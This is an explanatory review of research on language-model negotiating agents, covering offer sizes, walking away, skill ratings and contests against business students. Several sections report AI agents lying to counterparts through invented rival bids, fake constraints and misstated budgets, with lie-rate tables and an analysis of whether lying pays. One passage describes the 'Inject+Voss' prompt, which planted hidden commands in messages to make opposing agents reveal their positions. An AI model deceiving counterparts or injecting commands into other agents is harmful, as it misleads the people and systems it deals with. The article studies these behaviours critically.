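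In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, a University of Chicago working paper, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) put six models in the proposer's role with $10, $100, $1,000 or $10,000 to divide. The model acted either for itself or as adviser to a person, and the responder was either a person or another AI. Araujo and Uhlig describe three patterns: "Spock mode", which is close to the rational benchmark, "human mode", and an "altruistic mode" where the model gives away considerably more than half.

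| Model | Average offer | Change per tenfold rise in stake | Change when advising a person | Change when responder is a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | Unclear | −10.2 | +6.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | +5.7 | Unclear | −23.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 33.1% | −5.1 | −12.8 | +27.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | −9.3 | −71.6 | Unclear |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | −5.5 | Unclear | +6.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | −13.2 | −5.3 | +12.9 |

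Four of the six models became less generous as the stake rose, although a purely rational proposer would offer the same fraction of any sum. The estimates for Llama 3.2 imply an offer of about 83 per cent of $10 but only 44 per cent of $10,000. GPT-5 mini stayed near the rational benchmark at every stake, and Gemma became more generous.

Llama 3.3's average offer of 44 per cent looks human, but the model gave away nearly everything when it acted for itself and recommended offers of around 20 per cent when it advised a person. For a firm choosing an agent, how a model bargains for itself is therefore a poor guide to how it will bargain for someone else.

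The rational benchmark isn't always good advice either. When GPT-5 mini advised a person on splitting $10 with another person, the estimated offer was about 3 per cent, which most people would probably refuse. Araujo and Uhlig calculate that all six models fell well short of the achievable payoff, especially against human responders. They suspect that training models to be helpful produces the altruistic offers, but they didn't compare versions of a model with and without that training.

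### Leaving without a deal

Zhu and colleagues distinguish two ways a ZOPA can be empty. Either every possible contract breaks a firm requirement of one side or the other, or some contracts meet all the requirements but none beats both sides' BATNAs. To notice the second case, a negotiator has to calculate what the contracts are worth and compare them with the BATNAs.

Site Purchase, PieArena's screening scenario, removed more than a third of the models that played it. A model that correctly walks away 95 per cent of the time would have only a 74 per cent chance of passing all six runs.

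Zhu and colleagues report BATNA compliance for the 13 models in the final set. This is the rate at which a model's deals are at least as good for it as walking away. Across the three cross-play scenarios, without the harness, most models are at or close to 100 per cent. The exceptions are Grok 3 at 98.0, GPT-4.1 at 97.8, Gemini 2.5 Flash at 97.5 and ERNIE 4.5 at 95.0. The researchers suggest that these four models may accept deals too readily. But ERNIE 4.5 also had the lowest deal rate of the 13, at 78.9 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. The other three usually get the value of their own deals wrong, so they may have miscalculated these deals as better than walking away.

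A good deal was available in all three of those scenarios. Bergemann and colleagues' 200 items without a ZOPA are a harder test, and the results depended heavily on the buyer. Averaged over all five buyers, GPT-4.1 sold below its limit 2.3 per cent of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 1.9 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.7 per cent. Against o3 alone, the rates were 11.5, 9.5 and 3.5 per cent. Sales to o3 account for the whole of each average, so none of the three ever sold below its limit to any other buyer. PieArena's screen pits each model against a copy of itself, so passing it doesn't show that a model can refuse a bad deal under pressure from a stronger model.

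When an agent accepts offers through a tool call, ordinary software can block any acceptance beyond the reservation price. It is harder to write a rule for when to refuse a price within that limit, because the right choice depends on how much more the other side would concede.

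## Bluffing, lying and reputation

How much a buyer will concede depends partly on what it believes about the seller, and messages can change those beliefs in ways that an offer alone can't. In a message, a negotiator can state priorities, threaten to leave, or cite a cost or a rival bid that the other side can't check. Because each side's limit is private, each has a reason to misstate it.

In PieArena's property sale, the buyer and seller have $200,000 to divide. Suppose the seller invents a rival bid $150,000 above the lowest price it would accept. A buyer who believes this thinks only $50,000 is left to divide, and splitting that evenly gives the seller $175,000 of the real $200,000. If the invented bid is $210,000 above the seller's lowest price, a buyer who believes it walks away and both get nothing.

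Lying about priorities can backfire too. In the job offer example, a candidate might pretend to care mainly about a late start, hoping to get a concession in return for giving it up. An employer who believes this would do best to propose the halfway deal, which is worth 20 points less to the candidate than the high salary with an early start.

### Withholding, bluffing and stating a falsehood

The candidate's outside option is worth 30 points. Saying nothing about it is withholding. Threatening to walk away from a deal worth 40 points is a bluff, because the candidate would be better off accepting, but it is not a false statement of fact. Claiming to have a rival offer worth 65 points is a falsehood. Hua and colleagues' trained Craigslist buyer withheld its target price and stated falsehoods about the market.

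Early chat models could already do much of this. Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, recorded the private reasoning behind agents' messages on their platform, NegotiationArena. In one trade, GPT-4 planned to say it had a decent amount of a resource but withhold the exact number, which might have weakened its position. When the researchers told agents to act desperate, their payoffs against an ordinary GPT-4 rose by 20 per cent. One such buyer pleaded that its funds were very limited, although buyers in the standard version of the game have 100 units of currency and value the object at 60. An agent told to be cunning mocked an offer of $50 out of $100 and came away with $60. Because the researchers' instructions prompted the pleading and mockery, the results are evidence that GPT-4 gave way to emotional pressure, but they don't show how often a model would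 try such pressure unprompted.

### How PieArena counts lies and scores reputation

PieArena measures what models say when nobody has told them to play a character of this kind. Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-5 each transcript together with both sides' private instructions, and had it list every lie. A statement counts if it does one of three things:

- It invents a person, approval or constraint as leverage, such as a boss who has refused a higher figure.
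- It misstates the speaker's own private information, such as a BATNA or a budget.
- It misstates a rule of the scenario, for example by denying that signing bonuses have a cap.

Arithmetic mistakes about one's own points and vague remarks such as "budget is tight" don't count as lies, so the desperate buyer's plea about limited funds might not have counted. But the first category is broad enough to include a contractor that invents a supplier quote to support its price, as well as one that misstates a cost printed in its instructions. The lie rate is the number of lies divided by the number of messages, so a message with two lies counts twice.

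A second judge, GPT-5.2, scores reputation, meaning how suitable a negotiator seems for repeat business. It reads only the transcript and gives up to 100 points each for integrity, reliability, reciprocity, collaboration and conduct. Each score starts at 50 and changes only if there is evidence for it. Clear deception caps integrity at 35, and relying mainly on threats or ultimatums caps collaboration at 35. The reputation score is the average of the five, divided by 100. Neither judge is told which models are negotiating.

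To check the judges, two people who had practised on the same rubric independently scored 96 transcripts. Even they disagreed fairly often, with correlations of 0.64 for lie counts and 0.76 for reputation scores. Zhu and colleagues compared eight candidate judges with the average of the two people and chose the best for each task: GPT-5 for counting lies (a correlation of 0.755) and GPT-5.2 for scoring reputation (0.726). The choice mattered a great deal for lies, because Claude Opus 4.5, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3 all had correlations of 0.25 or less.

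Choosing the best judge on the same 96 transcripts probably inflates its score a little. Correlation also ignores the overall level, so a judge that found twice as many lies as people did could score just as well as one that found the same number. The ranking of the models is therefore more reliable than their rates of lying. OpenAI's judges found about 6 more lies per 100 messages in OpenAI models than the other judges' scores would predict. Leaving out every judge's scores for its own family moved no model more than two places in the ranking.

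### More lies when only price is at stake

The table gives lies per 100 messages in cross-play, without the harness.

| Model | All scenarios | Several issues | Price only | Reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 39.9 | 47.9 | 24.0 | 0.637 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9 | 33.2 | 35.4 | 0.644 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.7 | 23.3 | 50.4 | 0.618 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.8 | 23.4 | 36.2 | 0.632 |
| GPT-5 | 22.6 | 19.6 | 28.9 | 0.641 |
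| Grok 4.1 Fast | 18.2 | 16.1 | 22.7 | 0.605 |
| Grok 3 | 16.1 | 7.9 | 35.4 | 0.591 |
| Grok 4 | 11.3 | 6.7 | 20.6 | 0.612 |

Twelve of the 13 models lied more often when price was the only issue. The rate for o4-mini rose most, from 6.4 to 46.8. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a negotiator with only a price to discuss has to persuade with stories about costs, urgency and other quotes, which nobody can check. That is plausible, but Gemini 3 Pro's rate halved. All the price-only figures also come from one scenario, in which a homeowner haggles with a contractor, and another price negotiation might give the agents less to invent.

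The harness raised GPT-4.1's rate of lying from 32.9 to 45.7 lies per 100 messages and lowered Claude Opus 4.5's from 26.8 to 19.1.

Lying did little visible harm to a model's reputation. All five models in the table with more than 20 lies per 100 messages have better reputations than the three Grok models. Grok 3 Mini, which isn't in the table, lied least in both kinds of scenario and had the worst reputation of all 13 models, at 0.564. A likely reason is that the reputation judge doesn't see the private instructions, so it can catch a false claim only if the speaker contradicts it. Someone meeting the agent for the first time would be in the same position.

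### Does lying pay?

Zhu and colleagues examined 3,270 multi-issue deals that left both sides better off than their BATNAs. They compared agents' shares of the pie with the difference between the two agents' lie rates, controlling for the scenario, the harness, the models involved, and differences in reputation, arithmetic and output format. Telling one more lie per message than the other agent was associated with getting 3.23 percentage points more of the pie. A gap of 0.2 lies per message, roughly the difference between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4, would correspond to about 0.65 points, or $1,300 on a $200,000 pie.

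The calculation accounts for which models are playing, so the result can't be due only to stronger models also lying more. But it doesn't establish that lying raised earnings. An agent that happens to bargain hard in a particular run asks for more and makes more claims to justify it, so its lie rate and its share could both rise even if the claims persuaded nobody. The analysis also excludes price-only talks, where most models lied more, and failed talks, so it misses any losses from lies that destroyed a deal. A direct test would randomly instruct the same model either to stick to the facts or to misstate them when useful, then compare its average earnings with failed talks included.

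Agents with better reputations tended to get smaller shares. A full unit of reputation corresponds to a share 22.79 points smaller, but actual gaps in reputation are small, and a gap of one standard deviation (0.078) corresponds to about 1.8 points. Some of this is built into the scoring. The judge lowers an agent's reputation score for one-sided demands and raises it for acknowledging the other side's constraints, so an agent that gives a lot away will tend to get a better score.

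Reputation also had no consequences in PieArena. Every negotiation started afresh, so nobody could refuse to deal with a known liar or demand proof of its claims. A firm that buys from the same suppliers every month could lose deals because it had lied in earlier ones. Even if lying did cause the gain of 0.65 points, an agent that normally gets half the pie would lose that gain if about one deal in 80 fell through because of its record.

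### Bluffing without words

In *Cattle Trade* (Müller and Müller, 2026), agents can bluff but can't talk to each other. The benchmark adapts a card game in which four players collect sets of four animals. A player's score is the total value of its complete sets multiplied by the number of sets. Players get animals through auctions or by challenging an opponent who holds the same kind.

The challenger puts money cards face down. The opponent sees the number of cards but not their values. It can either accept the money unseen and hand over the animal, or make a hidden counteroffer. If it makes a counteroffer, the two swap their money, and whoever offered more wins the animal. Some cards are worth zero. An offer of only these cards wins the animal for nothing if the opponent accepts, but loses to a counteroffer of 10 coins.

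Seven inexpensive language models and three programs played 242 games. Sixty games were among language models only, 168 put one language model against three programs, and 14 were extra games for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of the three programs, TrackerAgent tracks cards and estimates opponents' money, SetRaceAgent tries to collect complete sets, and EconomyAgent limits its spending. The table covers the 98 games that Müller and Müller used for their main ranking. The rating reflects how often an agent finished ahead of others.

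| Agent | Rating | Offers worth zero | Points per coin spent | Auctions with a bid it couldn't pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.1 | 8.8% | 1.77 | 0.00% |
| TrackerAgent (program) | 28.7 | 27.0% | 1.55 | 0.00% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 28.0 | 7.0% | 1.46 | 0.35% |
| SetRaceAgent (program) | 27.3 | 23.0% | 1.46 | 0.00% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.4 | 15.7% | 0.80 | 0.43% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 23.9 | 17.0% | 0.70 | 0.49% |
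| GPT-5.4 Nano | 22.6 | 15.2% | 0.74 | 0.47% |
| EconomyAgent (program) | 22.1 | 30.6% | 0.78 | 0.00% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.8 | 15.6% | 0.69 | 0.87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 20.5 | 25.7% | 0.23 | 1.20% |

Frequent bluffing was not associated with winning. The two best language models bluffed least, although TrackerAgent came second while bluffing in more than a quarter of its challenges. Müller and Müller conclude that disciplined spending matters more than bluffing. Points per coin closely follows the ranking, but this is partly automatic because points also decide who wins.

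Bids that an agent couldn't afford are better evidence. Ordering the seven language models from fewest such bids to most gives almost the same order as the ranking. These bids occurred in at most 1.2 per cent of auctions, too few to decide many games directly, so they are probably a sign that a model had lost track of its money. Avoiding them isn't enough to win, since EconomyAgent never made one and still came eighth.

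The timing of a bluff seems to matter more than the number of bluffs. Gemini 3 Flash offered zero coins to opponents who had run out of money, because they could only tie and the challenger wins after three ties. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite once challenged for a goose when it had no money left, and its opponent needed only 10 coins to beat it. The target also matters, since TrackerAgent never accepted a hidden offer and so could not be bluffed, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted 51 per cent of the offers it received.

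Müller and Müller ran all the models at low reasoning effort, and stronger models might choose their bluffs better. Players in the game also can't invent costs or rival bids, so its results don't carry over to lying in conversation.

### Warmth and dominance

Tone can affect a negotiation even when every statement is true. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) invited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write prompts for negotiating agents. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini and negotiated with every other agent over a chair sale, a lease and a job offer, producing about 120,000 negotiations. GPT-4.5 then rated each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy, and for dominance, meaning assertiveness and a focus on one's own interests.

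For the two multi-issue scenarios, the results were:

| | Deals reached | Own points, all talks | Own points, deals only | Value created, deals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmer prompt | More | More | Fewer | No clear effect |
| More dominant prompt | No clear effect | No clear effect | More | Less |

Warm agents did better overall because they reached more deals, even though they got worse terms in them. Suppose a warm agent closes 80 per cent of its talks and earns 48 points per deal, while a cold one closes 65 per cent and earns 55. The warm agent averages 38.4 points per talk and the cold one 35.8. Warm agents also created more value across all talks, but not when only completed deals are counted.

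Using GPT-4o-mini may have made warmth look more effective, because that model closed far fewer deals than newer models in TERMS-Bench. An agent that already closes nearly every deal has little to gain from friendliness, and could still get worse terms by being friendly. People also wrote their own prompts, so the warm prompts may have been better in other ways.

MIT Sloan says the version of the study published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* covers more than 180,000 negotiations. In a press release, *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator*, MIT Sloan says that warm agents "consistently outperform" ruthless ones. In the study's first version, this is true of total points in the multi-issue scenarios but not of the terms of completed deals.

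The agent that claimed the most value, using a prompt called Inject+Voss, relied on hidden commands rather than charm or bluffing. It put the commands in its messages, which made opposing agents reveal their positions. Whenever an opponent then proposed terms worse than the position it had revealed, the agent asked, "how am I supposed to do that?" Opponents' ratings of the experience were among the worst 4 per cent in the contest. Inject+Voss didn't win overall because the organisers' ranking also counted those ratings. The contest therefore penalised a bad reputation, which PieArena's payoffs don't do.

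The winning prompt made its agent analyse priorities, price limits and the other side's likely interests before negotiating, and included safeguards against leaking that analysis. The agent reached deals in 81 per cent of its talks and ranked in the 99th percentile for value created, the 93rd for value claimed and the 97th for how opponents rated it.

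## Language models against people

A person may doubt a claim about a rival bid that another model would believe, or walk out over an opening price that another model would counter. Zhu and colleagues had business students negotiate with GPT-5 twice, once over a price and once over a job offer. Both experiments took place at the end of a negotiation course, and the students knew they were facing a chatbot.

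### A property sale and a job offer

The first was Main Street, the property sale with $200,000 to divide. Students played it in class during the last lecture, always selling to GPT-5. The researchers randomized who spoke first and whether GPT-5 used the harness. Of 89 students, 82 reached a deal. From those deals, the researchers randomly sampled 17 for each combination of first speaker and harness use, for a total of 68.

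The second exercise was Hire Talent, a negotiation over a job offer with seven terms. Students did it on their own time as a final assignment, right after a lesson on trading across issues. They played either the recruiter or the candidate against GPT-5, which always had the harness. Of the 55 students, 51 reached a deal, and the balanced sample has 40.

| Negotiation | Deals | Students' surplus | GPT-5's surplus | GPT-5's pie share | p |
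|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property, no harness | 34 | $83,721 | $116,279 | 58.1% | 0.019 |
| Property, harness | 34 | $75,176 | $124,824 | 62.4% | below 0.0001 |
| Property, all | 68 | $79,449 | $120,551 | 60.3% | below 0.0001 |
| Job offer, harness | 40 | 28,388 points | 22,682 points | 46.2% | 0.27 |

On price alone, GPT-5 clearly beat the seller, gaining about $41,000 more on average. The harness raised GPT-5's share by about four percentage points, but that could easily be chance (p = 0.21), so most of its advantage seems to come from bargaining ability it has without the harness. On the job offer, the students took 53.8 per cent of the pie, but the difference was not significant.

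### How well the claim of parity holds up

Zhu and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 matches or exceeds trained students at bargaining. In the negotiations against people, the evidence that it exceeds the students comes from the property sale, and the evidence that it matches them comes from the job offer.

The weakness of the property sale is that students always sold. In PieArena's other price negotiation, between a homeowner and a contractor, the researchers' statistical model implies that one role gets about 62 per cent of the pie when equally skilled models play without the harness. That advantage is as large as GPT-5's over the students. There is no such estimate for the property sale. GPT-5's 60.3 per cent overstates its skill if buyers have the easier role there, and understates it if sellers do, as in the tournament that Bergemann and colleagues ran. Having half of the students buy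 would have shown whether the role mattered.

In the job offer, 40 deals are too few to show that the students and GPT-5 did equally well. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the students' average share runs from 44.5 to 62.9 per cent, so the students could have a bigger advantage than GPT-5 had in the property sale, or GPT-5 could be moderately ahead. Zhu and colleagues calculate that they had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.465 standard deviations. Going by their published averages, that is about 14,300 points on an average pie of 51,070, or a split of 64 to 36. They could easily have missed a smaller advantage on either side.

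They accept this limit and claim only that they found no evidence of a medium or larger difference. They also calculate that the results are about three times as likely if the two sides are equally good as if one is better. This is weak support for equality, and the figure depends on how large a difference they assumed if one side is better.

Although the average share was near one half, the confidence interval implies a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points, so many deals must have been lopsided, some in the student's favour and some in GPT-5's. A firm that used GPT-5 for a single negotiation of this kind could do much better or much worse than parity.

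The students could have done better than in the property sale because they had just had a lesson on exactly this kind of negotiation, or because they worked on their own time, when some may have had help from a friend or another chatbot. The comparison therefore doesn't show that people do better against a model when there is more than a price to discuss.

The sample is narrow too. All the students were volunteers at one American business school, and only about half of those who named their programme were studying for an MBA. They faced only GPT-5, which had the highest estimated skill of the 13 models when models haggled with each other over a price. Most of the other models would probably have done less well against the same sellers.

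The students' incentives were modest. They received participation credit and individual feedback, wrote an analysis of their own strategy in place of a final paper, and could win $200 in a lottery. The lottery rewarded students for completing deals, regardless of the terms. Zhu and colleagues argue that training matters more than money in bargaining. They cite Camerer and Hogarth, who reviewed 74 experiments in 1999 and found that payment size made no substantial difference to average behaviour in bargaining.

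A 2011 comparison by Herbst and Schwarz is cited to answer the objection that students aren't professionals. Students with some training did better than untrained ones, and professional negotiators did not significantly outperform the trained students. This makes trained students a reasonable benchmark, although the argument again relies on researchers not finding a significant difference.

In the abstract of the paper's first version, from February 2026, the researchers claimed "AGI-level performance". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, usually understood as a system that matches people across most intellectual work. The researchers also called such agents "already intellectually and psychologically capable of deployment in high-stakes economic settings". In the current version, they claim only that the agent matches or exceeds this student baseline, though the students' results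 are the same in both versions. Two negotiations with students from one school could not have supported the earlier claim, and the newer wording is much closer to what the researchers measured.

### Similar totals by different routes

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared people and language models move by move in a trading game. The study was first released in 2025, and its main models were the May 2024 versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, so the scores are out of date. The comparison is still useful because it shows how equal scores can hide different ways of bargaining.

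Three players trade chips in two, three or four colours, and each starts with ten of every colour. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone. For each of the other colours, every player has a private value between 10 cents and $1. On a turn, one player offers some chips of one colour for some of another. The other two accept or decline at the same time, and if both accept, one of them, picked at random, makes the trade. The game ends after nine turns, three for each player. Players can see everyone's chips and all past offers, but they can't talk.

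Suppose a blue chip is worth $0.20 to player A and $0.90 to player B. If A gives B one blue chip for one green chip, A gains $0.30 and B gains $0.40.

To score a group, Qian and colleagues work out the largest total gain that any redistribution of the chips could produce. They look for the holdings a that maximize the total value

Σ v_ig · a_ig

where v_ig is what one chip of colour g is worth to player i, a_ig is how many of them the player ends up with, and the sum runs over all players and colours. The number of chips of each colour has to stay the same, nobody can hold fewer than zero, and nobody may finish with chips worth less than those they started with. All of these are sums of quantities multiplied by fixed values, which makes this a linear program, a type of problem that a computer can solve efficiently. The group's score is its actual total gain divided by this maximum.

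If A and B were the only players, with ten blue and ten green chips each, they would do best if A traded all ten blue chips for enough green ones, creating $7.00 of value. Trading only six blue chips would create $4.20, for a score of 0.60. Reaching 1.00 would take a planner who knew everyone's values, and Myerson and Satterthwaite's result explains why traders with private values usually fall short.

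The researchers recruited 216 people in the United States and put them in 72 groups that each played two games. Everyone received $4 plus their gain from one of the games. Copies of each language model then played from the same 144 starting positions. A Bayesian agent, a program written for this game, also played from those positions. It starts with all the values the other players might have, rules out any that conflict with the trades they accept or decline, and proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself.

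In the table, the last two columns cover accepted offers in the game with three colours.

| Players | Score, two colours | Score, three colours | Score, four colours | Proposer's average gain | Chips given per chip received |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.54 | $1.21 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.54 | $0.44 | 1.77 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.37 | $0.33 | 1.39 |
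| Bayesian agent | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.73 | $3.17 | 0.94 |

With these simple prompts, GPT-4o's scores did not differ significantly from people's in any version of the game. The evidence that they performed equally well is strongest with four colours, where the averages are the same and the standard errors are 0.03 for people and 0.02 for GPT-4o. With two colours, the standard error for people is 0.06, so GPT-4o could well have been better. A second prompt, which made the models draft several offers and choose one, changed the scores only slightly. Two newer but smaller models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, did worse than people, and about 90 per cent of their offers were one-for-one chip trades.

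GPT-4o earned about a third as much as a person did when another player accepted its offer. Groups of GPT-4o copies still scored as well as groups of people because the score adds up everyone's gains, and what one copy gave away went to another. Suppose player A trades six blue chips for six of player B's green ones. A gains $1.80 and B gains $2.40. If A asks for only three green chips, A gains $0.30 and B gains $3.90. In both cases, the total gain is $4.20 and the group scores 0.60.

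When copies of one model play each other, this generosity evens out over many games, since each copy receives about as often as it gives. It probably wouldn't even out against people, who gave roughly one chip for each chip they got. Qian and colleagues warn that such agents could concede far too much to tougher counterparts. They didn't test this, because they never put people and models in the same game.

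The Bayesian agents, by contrast, asked for more chips than they offered. The other players often refused, but the agents' groups created the most value. The agents had an advantage because they were built around the game's exact rules, and the researchers don't expect them to do as well in negotiations that depend on trust.

An agent that accepts too readily can also miss a better deal later. In one game, a player gave nine red chips for nine blue ones and gained $1.80. On the next turn, another player offered ten blue chips for ten red ones, which would have been worth $2.00, but the first player had only one red chip left. Qian and colleagues call this forced regret and report that it was common among GPT-4o agents. They counted only trades that benefited the agent immediately, because they couldn't tell why anyone would make a losing one, so their count leaves out the models' most generous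 trades.

The paper attributes people's one-for-one offers to a sense of fairness. In a survey after the game, 56 answers mentioned cooperation, but 112 mentioned profit. Swapping equal numbers of chips isn't necessarily fair when the chips have different values, and it is the easiest offer to work out. Players reported about the same mental effort with four chip colours as with two, which suggests that many were following a simple rule.

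The set-up may also have exaggerated the difference between people and models. When people drafted a proposal, the screen showed what their chips would be worth if someone accepted it. Models given the basic prompt had to calculate this themselves, so some of their apparent generosity was probably bad arithmetic. In the two-colour game, Gemini 1.5 Pro lost about 30 cents on its average accepted offer, although it had been instructed never to propose a trade that lost money.

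The near-even split in Hire Talent could hide such a difference. With the harness, GPT-5 told about 24 lies per 100 messages when it negotiated with other models. The pie shares don't show whether GPT-5 also lied to the students or how often the students lied to it.

### When people know that they face a machine

Qian and colleagues suspect that people would bargain harder if they knew that the other side was a model that concedes easily. PieArena can't test this, because all of its students knew they were facing a model. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) tested a related idea with an online experiment that changed only the opponents' labels. Every player was a person, but players saw each opponent marked as "Human" or "AI".

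The sample has 2,234 people in the United States, who played in groups of three. In each round, a group had two minutes to divide 12 points by choosing a split on a grid. Any two players could make a deal and leave the third with nothing. The same three people played ten rounds with the same labels, and nobody knew their own label. These are the results for groups that contained both labels:

| | Labelled Human | Labelled AI |
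|---|---|---|
| Average earnings per round | £0.879 | £0.725 |
| Part of the final deal | 88.2% | 83.5% |
| Average earnings when part of the deal | £0.996 | £0.873 |

Players labelled AI earned about 18 per cent less than those labelled Human. The difference was already there in the first offers. Players labelled Human who faced one opponent of each kind offered the "human" 3.33 points on average and the "AI" 2.39. Players labelled AI, who didn't know they had that label, made similar offers of 3.23 to the "human" and 2.58 to the "AI".

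Players labelled AI earned less than those labelled Human, partly because they were left out of deals (29 per cent of the gap) but mostly because they got worse terms (71 per cent). They got less even when all three players agreed on a split. Average earnings were £0.768 in groups where everyone was labelled AI and £0.805 in groups where everyone was labelled Human, so the label mostly changed who got the points and had little effect on how much the group earned.

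People made every decision under the same rules, so bad bargaining by a model can't explain why the AI-labelled players earned less. The other players offered them less, perhaps because they expected a machine to accept a smaller share or felt less obliged to be fair to one. Godazgar and colleagues can't separate these explanations.

Some groups read that the AI was acting on its own, and others that it was acting for a person. The researchers expected people to treat the AI better when it acted for a person, since a human would bear the loss. The gap in earnings was £0.160 when the AI acted on its own and £0.148 when it acted for a person. These gaps don't clearly differ, although the data don't rule out a modest difference. This is the most worrying result for someone who bargains through an AI agent, because it suggests that people may offer them less than they would face to face.

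GPT-5 took 60 per cent of the pie against the students in PieArena, even if they felt the same way about machines. But the two results can't simply be combined, because a real model can argue for a better price, unlike a label on a screen, and may concede more or less than a person would.

Disclosure may matter even more when the other side can leave. *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce*, a 2026 paper on AI sales agents, cites a large sales experiment by Luo and colleagues in which telling customers that the seller was an AI cut purchase rates by over 79 per cent. The experiment measured sales, so it doesn't show how disclosure affects the terms of a deal.

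Studies of trust outside bargaining have found similar results. *LLM or Human?* (2026) summarises 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann, who found that people consistently trusted individuals and organisations less after learning that they had used AI. The loss of trust was smaller among people who already thought well of AI, so the penalty might shrink as people get used to dealing with agents. There was little sign of this over the ten rounds that Godazgar and colleagues observed.

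## When one agent is stronger than the other

GPT-5 was always the buyer in the property sale, so its 60 per cent share of the pie may partly reflect that role rather than its strength. In cross-play every model takes both roles, so researchers can estimate each model's strength and see how the weaker side fares.

### Turning pie shares into a skill rating

Zhu and colleagues treat each pie share in PieArena's cross-play as a random draw from a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. The average of the curve depends on who is playing and in what position:

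average share of model i = logistic(θᵢ − θⱼ + first-speaker effect + role effect)

Here θ is a model's skill, and logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. When the other effects are zero, two equally skilled models can each expect half the pie. A skill gap of 0.4 raises the stronger model's expected share to 1/(1 + e⁻⁰·⁴), or about 0.60, which is $120,000 of a $200,000 pie, and a gap of 0.8 raises it to 0.69. A program fits all the skills and effects together by finding the values that make the observed shares most likely.

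Speaking first was a slight disadvantage in Service Quote, where a homeowner and a contractor haggle over a price. The estimated effect is −0.158, so if two models were equally skilled and their roles were equal, the first speaker would get about 46 per cent. In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, the seller named the first price and usually did better than the buyer. The results may differ because a model that speaks first in PieArena doesn't have to name a price. Roles matter more than speaking order in Service Quote. Their effect is 0.48, which is larger than the skill gap between most pairs of models.

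A simpler win-loss rating records only which side got more than half, so it treats a split of 51 to 49 like one of 90 to 10. Elo ratings, which come from chess, share this flaw and also depend on the order of the games. Zhu and colleagues tested the methods by fitting each one to nine tenths of the negotiations and predicting the pie shares in the rest. Their own model was off by 0.138 on average, compared with 0.165 for the win-loss rating and 0.169 for Elo.

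Most of that improvement seems to come from accounting for role and speaking order. When the researchers removed those two effects from their model, its error rose to 0.159, slightly above the 0.156 for a win-loss rating with its predictions rescaled to match pie shares. Using the exact shares apparently adds little unless the model also accounts for these effects.

An average error of 14 percentage points also means that luck has a large effect on any one deal. The published estimates imply that a model with a skill lead of 0.4 would get the larger share in about 76 per cent of Service Quote deals, but in only about 64 per cent of deals in Hire Talent, the job offer, where results vary much more. A firm that ran only a handful of trial negotiations could easily pick the weaker of two agents.

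### The leaderboard

The table gives estimated skills without the harness. Zhu and colleagues set Gemini 2.5 Flash at zero and measure the others relative to it.

| Model | All scenarios (95% interval) | Several issues | Price only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.22 (0.13 to 0.32) | 0.02 | 0.46 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.13 (0.04 to 0.22) | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.01 (−0.08 to 0.10) | −0.04 | 0.10 |
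| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 (reference) | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 3 | 0.00 (−0.09 to 0.09) | 0.07 | −0.09 |
| Grok 4 | −0.01 (−0.10 to 0.08) | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.02 (−0.12 to 0.07) | −0.03 | 0.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.04 (−0.14 to 0.05) | 0.18 | −0.32 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.07 (−0.16 to 0.03) | −0.14 | 0.03 |
| Grok 3 Mini | −0.18 (−0.27 to −0.08) | −0.15 | −0.21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.27 (−0.36 to −0.18) | −0.10 | −0.44 |
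| o4-mini | −0.28 (−0.38 to −0.19) | −0.48 | −0.03 |
| ERNIE 4.5 | −0.36 (−0.46 to −0.26) | −0.18 | −0.55 |

GPT-5 ranks first, but its interval overlaps with that of Grok 4.1 Fast. The seven models from GPT-5.2 down to GPT-4.1 are so close that the best would get only about 52 per cent of the pie against the worst, and their order could easily change in a repeat of the study. Even GPT-5 and ERNIE 4.5 would split the pie about 64 to 36, though on price alone the split would be about 73 to 27.

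An agent's overall rank doesn't show how well it does in each kind of negotiation. Claude Opus 4.5 ranks first when there are several issues to negotiate and eleventh when there is only a price. Gemini 3 Pro has the third-highest average pie share of the 13 agents but ranks seventh overall. It did very well in Hire Talent (0.60) and badly in IP License (−0.22), and the statistical model gives less weight to Hire Talent because its results are so noisy. Someone choosing an agent to negotiate job offers should look at the Hire Talent results instead of the overall ranking. The ratings also leave out failed talks, so they overstate how well Gemini 2.5 Flash does. It reached a deal only 84 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent for GPT-5.

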